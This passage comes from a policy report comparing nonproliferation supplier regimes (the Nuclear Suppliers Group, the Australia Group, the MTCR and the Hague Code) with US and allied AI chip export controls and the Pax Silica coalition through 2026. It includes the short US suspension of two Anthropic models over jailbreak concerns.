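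Meridian could get around the rule by ordering through a newly registered company, because the buyer would no longer be the same. B would also have no duty to consult if A's refusal had expired, or if A had used its catch-all power to stop an unlisted item. A manufacturer outside the group would be free to sell.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar rule for dual-use goods in 1992. The rule is more useful as a warning system than as a ban, and it could support safety conditions as well as embargoes. If one government refused to supply chips to a data centre that had failed a security inspection, a second government would at least have to ask why before approving the sale.

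### How chemical and biological lists became national law

The Australia Group at first controlled exports of the ingredients of chemical weapons. After investigators exposed a network of Western suppliers behind a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya in the late 1980s, members tightened their controls. They extended them to biological weapons in 1991 and later to manufacturing equipment, software and related technology. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Australia Group (AG)*, all members now require licenses for exports of more than 60 chemical precursors.

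*Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated*, a bulletin from the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that from 23 December 2024 US exporters needed licences for automated peptide synthesisers and two substances because the group had agreed to add them to its control lists.

Countries that have no part in writing the lists also use them. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have effective export controls to keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. Officials building such a system from nothing could save years of technical work by copying an existing list. Brockmann (2025), a SIPRI researcher writing for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, reports that most states that have introduced controls since then use some version of the Australia Group's lists. Many take them from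 the European Union, which merges the lists of all four supplier regimes into one. Singapore and the Philippines have adopted the lists without being members.

Few of these countries have made a formal commitment. Kazakhstan is the only state that adheres to the Australia Group's guidelines, while four adhere to the missile regime and six to the nuclear group. Brockmann suggests that governments see adherence as second-class membership with few clear benefits. A useful technical list can evidently spread much further than the political arrangement behind it. This gives some reason to hope that outsiders will adopt a coalition's AI safety tests, though an export list is easier to copy than a testing programme.

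Under the group's guidelines, a licensing officer should consider the buyer's past conduct, the strength of its country's export controls and the risk of theft by terrorists, as well as the goods themselves. Where possible, the officer should also find out whether the buyer can handle and store the item securely, which adds a modest safety condition to a rule against proliferation.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the cartel objection

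The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its parties and has its own inspectors. It also restricts trade in the chemicals on its schedules. The Australia Group adds detailed rules about what to sell and to whom, and its lists include precursors and dual-use equipment that the convention's schedules don't cover.

Developing countries disputed this division of labour from the start. Article XI of the convention protects economic and technical development, and non-aligned states argued that it would rule out separate barriers to trade in chemicals. The group's members replied that their controls served the convention's purpose and that they did not intend to impede harmless trade. Both sides could cite the convention, which promises trade for peaceful purposes but also forbids its parties to help anyone acquire chemical weapons.

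Under the group's guidelines, the exporting government alone decides whether a sale is harmless. It may also license exports faster to destinations that it judges to have excellent non-proliferation credentials, which leaves room to favour allies. A refused buyer cannot appeal to any neutral body within the group.

Critics conclude that supplier groups are cartels of the countries that already have the technology. In the account reprinted by the NPT Briefing Book, the nuclear suppliers accept that outsiders took no part in writing the guidelines and that some of those outsiders suspect the group of depriving them of nuclear technology. The suppliers reply that their aim has always been to prevent proliferation and so make peaceful trade possible.

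Calling the Nuclear Suppliers Group a "cartel" is misleading if the word means an agreement to limit supply or fix prices. The group has no mechanism for limiting supply, and its members compete for reactor contracts. The charge has some merit for enrichment. Under the group's guidelines, new buyers should receive machines they cannot copy, while partners in existing multinational enrichment companies may share the underlying technology among themselves. The suppliers would answer that this keeps bomb-making knowledge in fewer hands and that any state meeting the criteria can still buy enrichment capacity, but the rule also protects the commercial position of established firms.

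Resentment of the groups is still strong enough to win votes. In 2021, 2022 and 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on the peaceful use of technology that China had tabled and many states understood as criticism of the supplier regimes. According to Brockmann, every Australia Group country voted against them or abstained. Kazakhstan, the group's one adherent (a non-member that follows its rules), voted for all three. A government can evidently follow the group's rules and still object to having no say in them, and a coalition that wrote AI safety rules only for its customers should expect the same reaction.

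### From missile controls to the Hague Code of Conduct

Conditions are harder to enforce on missile sales than on nuclear sales. Inspectors can measure uranium and seal a storeroom, but the buyer of a rocket meant to launch satellites can later use it to carry a warhead. The Missile Technology Control Regime therefore relies more on refusing sales. Its members ban the export of factories for larger rockets and drones, and they apply a strong presumption against selling the rockets and drones themselves or their major subsystems, whatever the stated purpose. They consider less sensitive items, such as many components and materials, case by case.

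By the late 1990s, it was clear that the members' export rules could not stop countries that produced their own missiles. North Korea was selling missiles and belonged to no supplier regime, and countries such as Iran and Pakistan were making their own. The members therefore drafted a code of conduct on missiles themselves and opened it to negotiation with other governments. The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation began on 25 November 2002 with 93 participating states, and more than 140 have now subscribed.

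Subscribing states promise to show restraint in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce their stocks where possible. Each year they outline their missile and space-launch policies and report the number and general class of rockets they have launched. Before a launch or test flight, they notify the others of the general class of vehicle, the planned time, the launch area and the direction of flight.

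The launch notices are a form of safety cooperation because they reduce the chance that one country will mistake another's test for an attack. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the operators. Notices help only if the receiving government passes them to the people who need them, and the same would be true of warnings about dangerous AI systems.

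The code gained members because its requirements were light. It is not legally binding, has no inspectors and does not cover cruise missiles. China, Iran and North Korea have not joined. But the code set expectations for members' own missiles, which the missile regime had never done. It also dropped the requirements that make supplier regimes exclusive, so a state can join without any other member's approval and without adopting a control list.

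### Whether the groups changed behaviour

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the nuclear supplier group's latest account of its own work, reports that members have refused listed goods to few NPT parties. Refusals may be rare because buyers accepted the conditions in order to trade, which would be a sign of success, or because members were too eager to sell. The low number of refusals doesn't show which explanation is right.

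Research on nuclear trade suggests that sales for peaceful use can contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk.

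Governments may have sought civil nuclear help because they already wanted a weapon, so cause and effect are hard to separate. The study also covers 51 years, 42 of them before the full-scope safeguards condition, so Fuhrmann's results are better evidence that civil nuclear help can be dangerous than that the present conditions fail. They suggest that a promise of peaceful use is weak protection on its own, because the buyer keeps the skills it acquires.

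Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) analyzed a data set of the most sensitive nuclear transfers and found that strategic circumstances explained them better than economic motives did. For example, a state was more likely to help a country that shared an enemy with it. The supplier groups' procedures are well suited to preventing sellers from competing for orders, but they offer less protection against a government that wants a friendly country to have the weapon.

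Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, give a more favourable account of the wider system that the nuclear group belongs to. Scholars often explain the NPT either as a grand bargain, which most states keep because it serves them, or as a cartel, in which the superpowers force others to comply. Coe and Vaynman argue that widespread non-proliferation needs both. The superpowers had to work together to coerce the few states that would not comply voluntarily, and this was feasible only because most others would.

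Coe and Vaynman document American and Soviet collusion in negotiating and enforcing the treaty. They trace it to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation, which had disrupted relations within their alliances. China broke with Moscow, for example, and France asserted its independence from Washington. Coe and Vaynman also test their theory on data about how the two superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and they find support for its predictions.

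Coe and Vaynman's data bear most directly on enforcement. Their further claim, that the regime substantially reduced the number of nuclear states, follows from their theory and contradicts earlier studies. It also concerns the NPT as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of the suppliers' guidelines. But if they are right, the collusion between rivals criticized in the cartel objection helped make the system work, because it gave the rules force. The consent of most other states kept enforcement manageable. A coalition with only one of the two leading AI powers would lack that collusion between rivals, however many allies it recruited.

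Buyers also find ways around control lists. By the early 1990s, investigators had found that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had bought dual-use goods that were not on the nuclear suppliers' list and used them to make equipment that was on it. The suppliers responded with a second list covering dual-use goods, and in 2004 they added a catch-all rule for unlisted goods. Buyers can get around AI chip controls in similar ways, by combining unrestricted parts or designing around a technical threshold.

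### The four tests applied

The table compares the three supplier groups and the code that grew out of one of them.

| Group | Do rules bind members' own conduct? | Do members share safety knowledge? | Does anyone check? | Can a rival join by meeting a standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Partly, when members buy | Some, on protecting and operating plants | IAEA inspects buyers | Can adhere freely; membership needs consensus |
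| Australia Group | Through the weapons conventions | Little beyond trade and enforcement | Inspectors for chemical weapons, none for biological | Can adhere freely; membership needs consensus |
| MTCR | Only as exporters | Almost none | No | Can adhere freely; membership needs consensus |
| Hague Code | Yes, by political promise | Launch notices and yearly declarations | No | Yes, by subscribing |

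The Nuclear Suppliers Group is strongest on checking compliance, largely because a separate organisation, the IAEA, carries out the inspections. Buyers can accept IAEA inspectors more easily than the seller's officials because they belong to the agency themselves. The group is weaker on its members' own conduct, because the nuclear-weapon states are exempt from full-scope safeguards. The complaint that the rules bind buyers more than members is therefore accurate for those states, but not for most other members.

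The Australia Group avoids this inequality because the chemical and biological conventions allow no party to keep the weapons. Its meetings deal mainly with licensing, smuggling and new technologies that may need controls. The group is a good model for adding export rules to an existing safety norm, but AI has no comparable treaty to start from.

Of the three groups, the MTCR comes closest to pure denial, although its rules apply to friends as well as rivals. Yet it produced the Hague Code, which is the best evidence in the groups' history that a restricting coalition can start wider cooperation. Its members had the expertise to write a first draft and a reason to want outsiders to sign. They succeeded by putting the new commitments in a separate arrangement that any state could join, while keeping their export controls in the MTCR.

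## Allied controls on AI chips and models since 2022

CoCom could restrict an item only after every member had agreed, but the United States acted on AI chips before its allies did. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the machines that make them, and barred Americans from helping to produce advanced chips there without a licence. One US official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

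### Which government controls which step

An AI chip depends on companies in several countries. An American firm such as Nvidia designs it. A foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, then manufactures it, usually in Taiwan. The foundry uses lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. The finished processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

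| Step | Leading suppliers | Governments with direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking machines | American, Japanese and Dutch firms | United States, Japan, Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

A government can block a step in chipmaking by itself if its country has the only supplier of the necessary equipment, as the Netherlands does with extreme ultraviolet machines. When several countries make similar equipment, they have to restrict it together. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary until January 2025, said she had to make sure that "China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

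### The American rules from 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rules added high-performance chips and related machines and software to the US control list. They also required a licence for unlisted goods that a Chinese factory would use to make advanced chips. Logic chips, which do the calculating, counted as advanced if they were made with a manufacturing process labelled 16 nanometres or below. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if no American goods were involved.

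Before then, Washington had used this last kind of restriction against weapons of mass destruction. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, extended it by reasoning that helping China make advanced chips could amount to supporting such weapons. BIS thus used a legal tool designed for non-proliferation to slow China's chip industry.

Nvidia responded by selling China slightly slower chips, which BIS judged "nearly comparable" for training AI models. In October 2023 the United States extended the controls to many more chips and chipmaking machines. BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. That December, Raimondo said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up." The controls are a form of denial, because a Chinese laboratory could not escape them by handling its models more carefully.

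The rules of December 2024 closed further gaps. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software and technology. BIS also added 140 companies to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The rules greatly extended American authority over goods made abroad.

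### How Washington brought its allies into line

The United States negotiated controls with the governments that mattered most because it could not work through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement's rules forbid targeting a particular state, Russia can veto additions to its lists, and additions can take up to three years even in good conditions. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls in 2023.

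Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, recounts that some officials and business leaders in Tokyo feared that export controls would provoke Beijing and harm firms with many Chinese customers. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that his country "won't just swallow" Dutch restrictions. Park argues that Washington should acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. CoCom's members faced less of this problem because they traded little with the Soviet bloc.

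Each government also needed a basis in its own law. The Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Its June 2023 rule required licences for previously uncontrolled chipmaking equipment. Japan used a 1949 foreign-exchange and trade law to require licences for 23 types of equipment.

Neither ally could simply copy the American system. CSIS found that no ally had a meaningful equivalent of the American rule on foreign-made goods, and that only Taiwan had anything close to a China-wide control on advanced chips. Japan's list of restricted organisations covered only those involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, while the European Union had no such list and had to use sanctions instead. CSIS still concluded that legal authority was only part of the problem,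 because allies could generally control more equipment if they were willing to impose and enforce the rules.

When persuasion is not enough, the United States can use its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Under the December 2024 version, an etching machine that a South Korean company builds in South Korea and sells to a Chinese chipmaker may need an American licence if it contains even one US-origin chip. Any chip made with American equipment counts as US-origin, wherever the factory is, and CSIS notes that this effectively covers every chip in the world.

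The December 2024 rule exempted equipment exported from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption gave a government a strong reason to adopt similar controls, because its own officials, rather than BIS, would then decide on licences. Washington had used a milder version of this incentive when CoCom existed.

China has adopted some of the same tools. Its export-control regulation of October 2024 provided for an equivalent of the US Entity List, and recent changes allow Beijing to apply its controls to particular countries and to goods outside China. An allied manufacturer may therefore need permission from both Washington and Beijing for a single sale.

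Bilateral requests align allies' controls faster than CoCom did, but they leave less for safety cooperation to build on. At CoCom's weekly meetings, members had to agree on technical definitions and explain their decisions to one another. A bilateral request to restrict a machine requires much less shared work. CSIS can describe the bargain between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands only as a "reported deal". A government that complies to avoid American licensing also has little reason to take on further obligations.

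### The Diffusion Framework's security conditions

In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the United States issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and the weights of some AI models. Of these measures, it came closest to the conditions that nuclear suppliers attach to reactor sales. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Britain, could buy chips with few limits. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries each faced a limit on how much computing power they could import.

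A data-centre operator could avoid the national limits by becoming a "validated end user", a customer that BIS approves in advance. To qualify, it had to protect the chips physically, vet its staff, report regularly to BIS, allow visits by American officials and meet the cybersecurity standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems.

The framework also governed where companies could build. An approved operator based in one of the eighteen partner countries could apply for a global authorisation, but had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries. It could place no more than 7 percent in any other single country. A government in the middle group could double its national limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

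The US control list also included model weights for the first time. The entry covered only unpublished weights of models whose training used more than 10^26 computational operations in total.

These were conditions of supply for countries in the middle group. An operator in India or Saudi Arabia could obtain more chips by changing its conduct, much as a buyer can obtain a nuclear reactor by accepting inspections. The security requirements also helped safety, because anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and good protection makes theft harder for both rival states and criminal groups.

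The conditions for approving a data centre covered the security of the building and the company's connections. They did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, fix unsafe behaviour or report an accident, so an approved data centre could be used to train a model that no outside evaluator had examined. The rule on weights applied only to exports, so an American laboratory that kept its weights on servers at home had no new duty to protect them. The framework was not a safety norm, because the United States had not accepted the obligations it set for others.

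The visits raised another difficulty because data centres would have admitted US officials rather than neutral inspectors like the IAEA's, and US companies might be their competitors. Washington could have limited this problem by handing inspections to a neutral body, but none existed for AI.

In May 2025, shortly before most of the framework's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the rule that replaced the framework, reports protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Park presents the framework as part of a strategy of close coordination with allied governments, but the protests suggest that some of these governments saw it differently. One reason may have been the framework's ranking of countries, which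 put Israel and Singapore, both later founders of Pax Silica, in the middle group.

The framework's failure is evidence against a global ranking drawn up by one government. We can infer little from it about whether data-centre operators would accept security standards in exchange for chips, because the framework collapsed before anyone could learn how many would.

### Chip sales to China and the rule of November 2026

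The next conditions on selling chips to China were more about money. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, but reversed course that summer. Nvidia then agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received a 25 percent share.

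In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications for chips of this class case by case instead of presuming refusal. It required checks on customers and independent testing in the United States, but the tests were meant to confirm the chips' performance. A revenue share gives the seller's government a reason to approve more sales but does not make the buyer safer. Park adds that reports of disagreement in Washington over such exports made the American effort less credible to allies whose firms were giving up Chinese business.

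Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, for example by renting time on American chips in a Malaysian data centre and training their models over the internet. In 2009 BIS had concluded that providing computing power in this way was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore lawfully serve customers in countries to which exports of the chips required a licence.

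BIS narrowed this exception with a rule announced on 16 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The rule sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. An operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites, because BIS adds their capacity together. An operator also needs a licence to buy the chips for a permitted customer and later switch them to a Chinese one. Data centres that already served such companies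 above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue.

Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States can qualify for an exclusion if the exporter reports the transaction. An American company's data centre in Malaysia may therefore receive chips without the licence that a Malaysian-owned one needs. Singapore is subject to the requirement even though it belongs to both Pax Silica and the AI testing network.

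The rule has little safety content. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the restricted countries. Johnson links the restrictions to growing concern about AI's role in hacking and bioweapon design. Those dangers could justify testing models or limiting particular uses, but the main provisions that Morrison Foerster lists depend on where a company is based and how much computing power it gets. Use matters only in the remote-access controls, which exempt systems for online retailers and social media companies. The Commerce Department considers these less of a security threat.

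The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Framework, including the control-list entry for model weights, which was the part most concerned with keeping models secure. It left in place the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the United States kept much of its power over other countries' exports.

The delay had weakened the controls. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department postponed a replacement rule. BIS (2026) described its new rule as a way to stop the use of remote computing to get around restrictions on physical shipments, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

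The rule came out as Trump was leaving for China. It took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Reuters pointed out that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings, but the Commerce Department was also under pressure at home over reports of smuggling. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of stretching the meaning of national security, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), and Beijing promised to take any countermeasures it considered necessary.

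The meeting still went ahead. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders' earlier meetings that year had produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. A new restriction evidently need not end talks between rivals. But if Washington issues restrictions partly to gain an advantage in negotiations, Beijing has more reason to treat any safety condition attached to them as a bargaining tactic.

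### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to the use of AI models, and this time its allies' citizens lost access too. Anthropic, an American AI company, had just released Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking, and it offered selected users a related model, Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

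After a US order limited foreign access to two of its top-tier AI models, Anthropic disabled both for everyone, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account, explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time. Earlier controls had focused on the chips and tools behind AI. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, called the order a major escalation.

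The government feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company had examined a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge how serious it was.

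American users were the first to get a model back. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned worldwide the next day.

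The terms of that settlement were closer to safety rules than anything in the chip controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release. These promises concern the conduct of a leading American developer, which the Diffusion Framework did not regulate.

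But they came from a dispute between one government and one company. Allied governments did not help write them and have no right under them to receive test results or warnings. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company hoped the arrangement might begin a template for global coordination, but other governments would first need some part in running it.

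The episode also showed that taking part in safety work gives an ally little protection. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The order still covered British users on the same terms as Chinese users and, read literally, applied to the institute's British testers too. Cutting off allied evaluators could delay the discovery of a dangerous flaw.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to withdraw access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Their reaction is evidence of political concern in Europe, though not of a formal protest by allied governments. The concern was reasonable, because a hospital or bank that builds its security around an American model can lose access to it overnight, even if it has broken no rule and its government has adopted every export control Washington requested.

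A supplier sometimes has good reason to cut off access quickly, since waiting for every ally to agree could leave a dangerous model in use for weeks. Nuclear suppliers consult one another after a breach, which offers a partial precedent. An AI agreement could allow an emergency suspension but require the supplier to share its evidence with allied testing institutes, let them keep working on the model, and set conditions for restoring access. Without such guarantees, allies have more reason to develop their own models or buy them elsewhere. If AI users turned away from American products, as some Western customers did in the 1980s, the US government would have less influence over how safely they used the technology.

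## Pax Silica: what its members have agreed to

The United States aligned its allies' chip controls one government at a time, without a text that they had all signed. Pax Silica has three joint texts: a founding Declaration of December 2025, a statement on AI policy of June 2026 and the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. A different group of governments signed each one. All three are political statements without the force of a treaty, and they deal mainly with supply, investment and protection against theft.

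### The founding Declaration

Seven governments signed the Declaration on 12 December 2025, according to *Pax Silica* (2026), Hudson Institute's page for a talk by Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed the initiative. The full text, only about 500 words, is attached to the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories call a reliable supply chain indispensable to their economic security. They encourage joint work at every stage of AI production, from refining minerals and generating energy to making chips and building frontier models, and look to private industry for much of the money.

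Two clauses of the Pax Silica Declaration come close to a bargain. In one, members say they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. In the other, they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies against "undue access, influence, or control" of sensitive technologies. A government that protects American technology can therefore hope for a steadier supply of it, although the Declaration doesn't make supply conditional on protection.

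The enforcement clause is the main reason to call Pax Silica a technology-control coalition. It covers only each member's own policies, and the Declaration has no control list or no-undercut rule. If a member licensed a sale of chipmaking machines to China, the others could complain, but they could not say it had broken a promise.

NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* prints a harsher version of the Declaration, which cites President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy. It would commit signatories to protect technology from "countries or entities of concern" and to build only networks free of such countries' control. Neither phrase is in the Japanese copy, and the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* has the same wording as Japan's. The harsher text may be an American draft that other governments softened before they signed.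 If so, some founders wanted a supply agreement that did not single out China, which would leave them freer to deal with Beijing on other matters, including safety.

A government that wanted joint testing of AI models could cite the Declaration's description of "trustworthy systems" as essential to members' security and prosperity. But it doesn't define trustworthiness. Elsewhere it applies the word "trusted" to partners, suppliers and networks, which suggests that its drafters cared more about who builds a system than about how the system behaves.

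### The AI Opportunity Statement

At a second summit in Washington in June 2026, 35 governments signed a statement on AI policy. At least ten of them had not signed the Declaration. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out three priorities.

The first priority is "pro-innovation regulation". Signatories support policies that advance technology and attract investment, and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and scale secure and trusted AI. Under the second, they plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and will explore exporting their AI technology together. Under the third, which covers private industry, they want to ease the flow of venture capital across borders, widen access to computing power and support both open and closed AI models. Every commitment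 is worded softly, with verbs such as "aim", "plan", "seek" and "endeavor".

MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg also presented it as an alternative to restrictions, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026). The statement the governments signed is milder, because it never mentions strict regulation. A signatory could still require safety tests and argue that clear rules attract investment.

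The statement nonetheless makes binding safety rules less likely within this group. A member that proposed compulsory testing before a model's release would have to explain how the delay promoted growth, and companies that opposed the proposal could point out that the member had signed the statement. Voluntary cooperation would fit the statement more easily. Governments could, for example, agree to accept one another's test results, so that developers would not have to repeat the same evaluation in several countries. That would lower companies' costs and give testing institutes a common method.

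Support for open models creates a different problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them without agreeing to any conditions of supply. A group that wanted to keep dangerous models secure would have to decide which models were too capable to publish, and the statement gives no basis for deciding.

The promise of access also gave members little protection in a crisis. When governments met at the summit on 25 June, the American order of 12 June still barred users in every other member state from Anthropic's two newest models. Neither text gave those governments a right to be consulted about the order or to appeal against it.

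### The San Francisco Declaration

The seven founders (Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed the third and most detailed text on 15 November 2026, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, whose government licenses ASML's lithography machines, had joined Pax Silica by June but did not sign it.

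The signatories agreed that they want to protect sensitive technologies (including goods, software, materials and knowledge) and critical infrastructure (such as ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms), according to a Times of Oman report on the State Department's announcement. They also agreed to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, address economic coercion and enforce their own protective policies more strongly.

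They proposed five working groups:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of "super intelligence" in key sectors of the economy
- supply-chain cooperation across the technologies behind it
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs, which are meant as secure sites for industry
- security and resilience

None of these titles mentions testing models, reporting accidents or keeping AI under human control. The omission is striking because "super intelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, which is the kind people most fear losing control of.

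The fifth group is the most likely place for safety work, because software and knowledge are on the protected list and model weights could count as either. But the harms the declaration describes are theft, illicit transfer, hostile control, disruption and exposure of data. Most of these begin with outside interference, and good security reduces them. It doesn't prevent a model from behaving dangerously when its rightful owner uses it. Members could widen the group's remit to include such failures without a new declaration.

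The State Department claimed that the declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the declaration creates no trade bans, tariffs or treaty-like obligations and that specific measures depend on later decisions. Those decisions matter more for safety cooperation than the declaration does, because working groups of officials who meet regularly could develop habits like those of CoCom's committees.

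### Counting the members

Published counts of Pax Silica's members range from seven to 35, mostly because they refer to different dates and different texts.

| Date | Count | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 | First signatories of the Declaration |
| Early 2026 | 11 | Signatories of the Declaration |
| 25 June 2026 | 22 | Signatories of the Declaration, including some due to sign that week |
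| June 2026 | 35 | Signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement |
| August 2026 | 25 | Signatories of the Declaration |
| November 2026 | 10 | Signatories of the San Francisco Declaration |

Some accounts name nine founders because they include the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which attended the first summit but were not among the first seven to sign. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives the figure of 11 for the December launch, but that was more likely the total when the article appeared some weeks later. India had joined by then, on the last day of an AI summit it hosted. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, had expected India to join but not so quickly.

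Helberg put the total at 22 members at the June summit, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The newcomers included Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. This matches ITIF's figure if Taiwan, a guest at the first summit, is excluded.

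As the group grew, it became more useful for securing supplies, but it also brought in governments with very different stakes in frontier AI. A mining country can sign a pledge on minerals even if it has no AI laboratory whose models need testing. Fewer members would probably have to write any safety rules, as the ten did with the San Francisco text.

### A choice between Washington and Beijing

According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026), in August 2026 the State Department had a letter ready to send to the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement, telling them they had to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's competing framework. The report is good evidence of what American officials wanted, but it doesn't establish that any government received the letter or complied.

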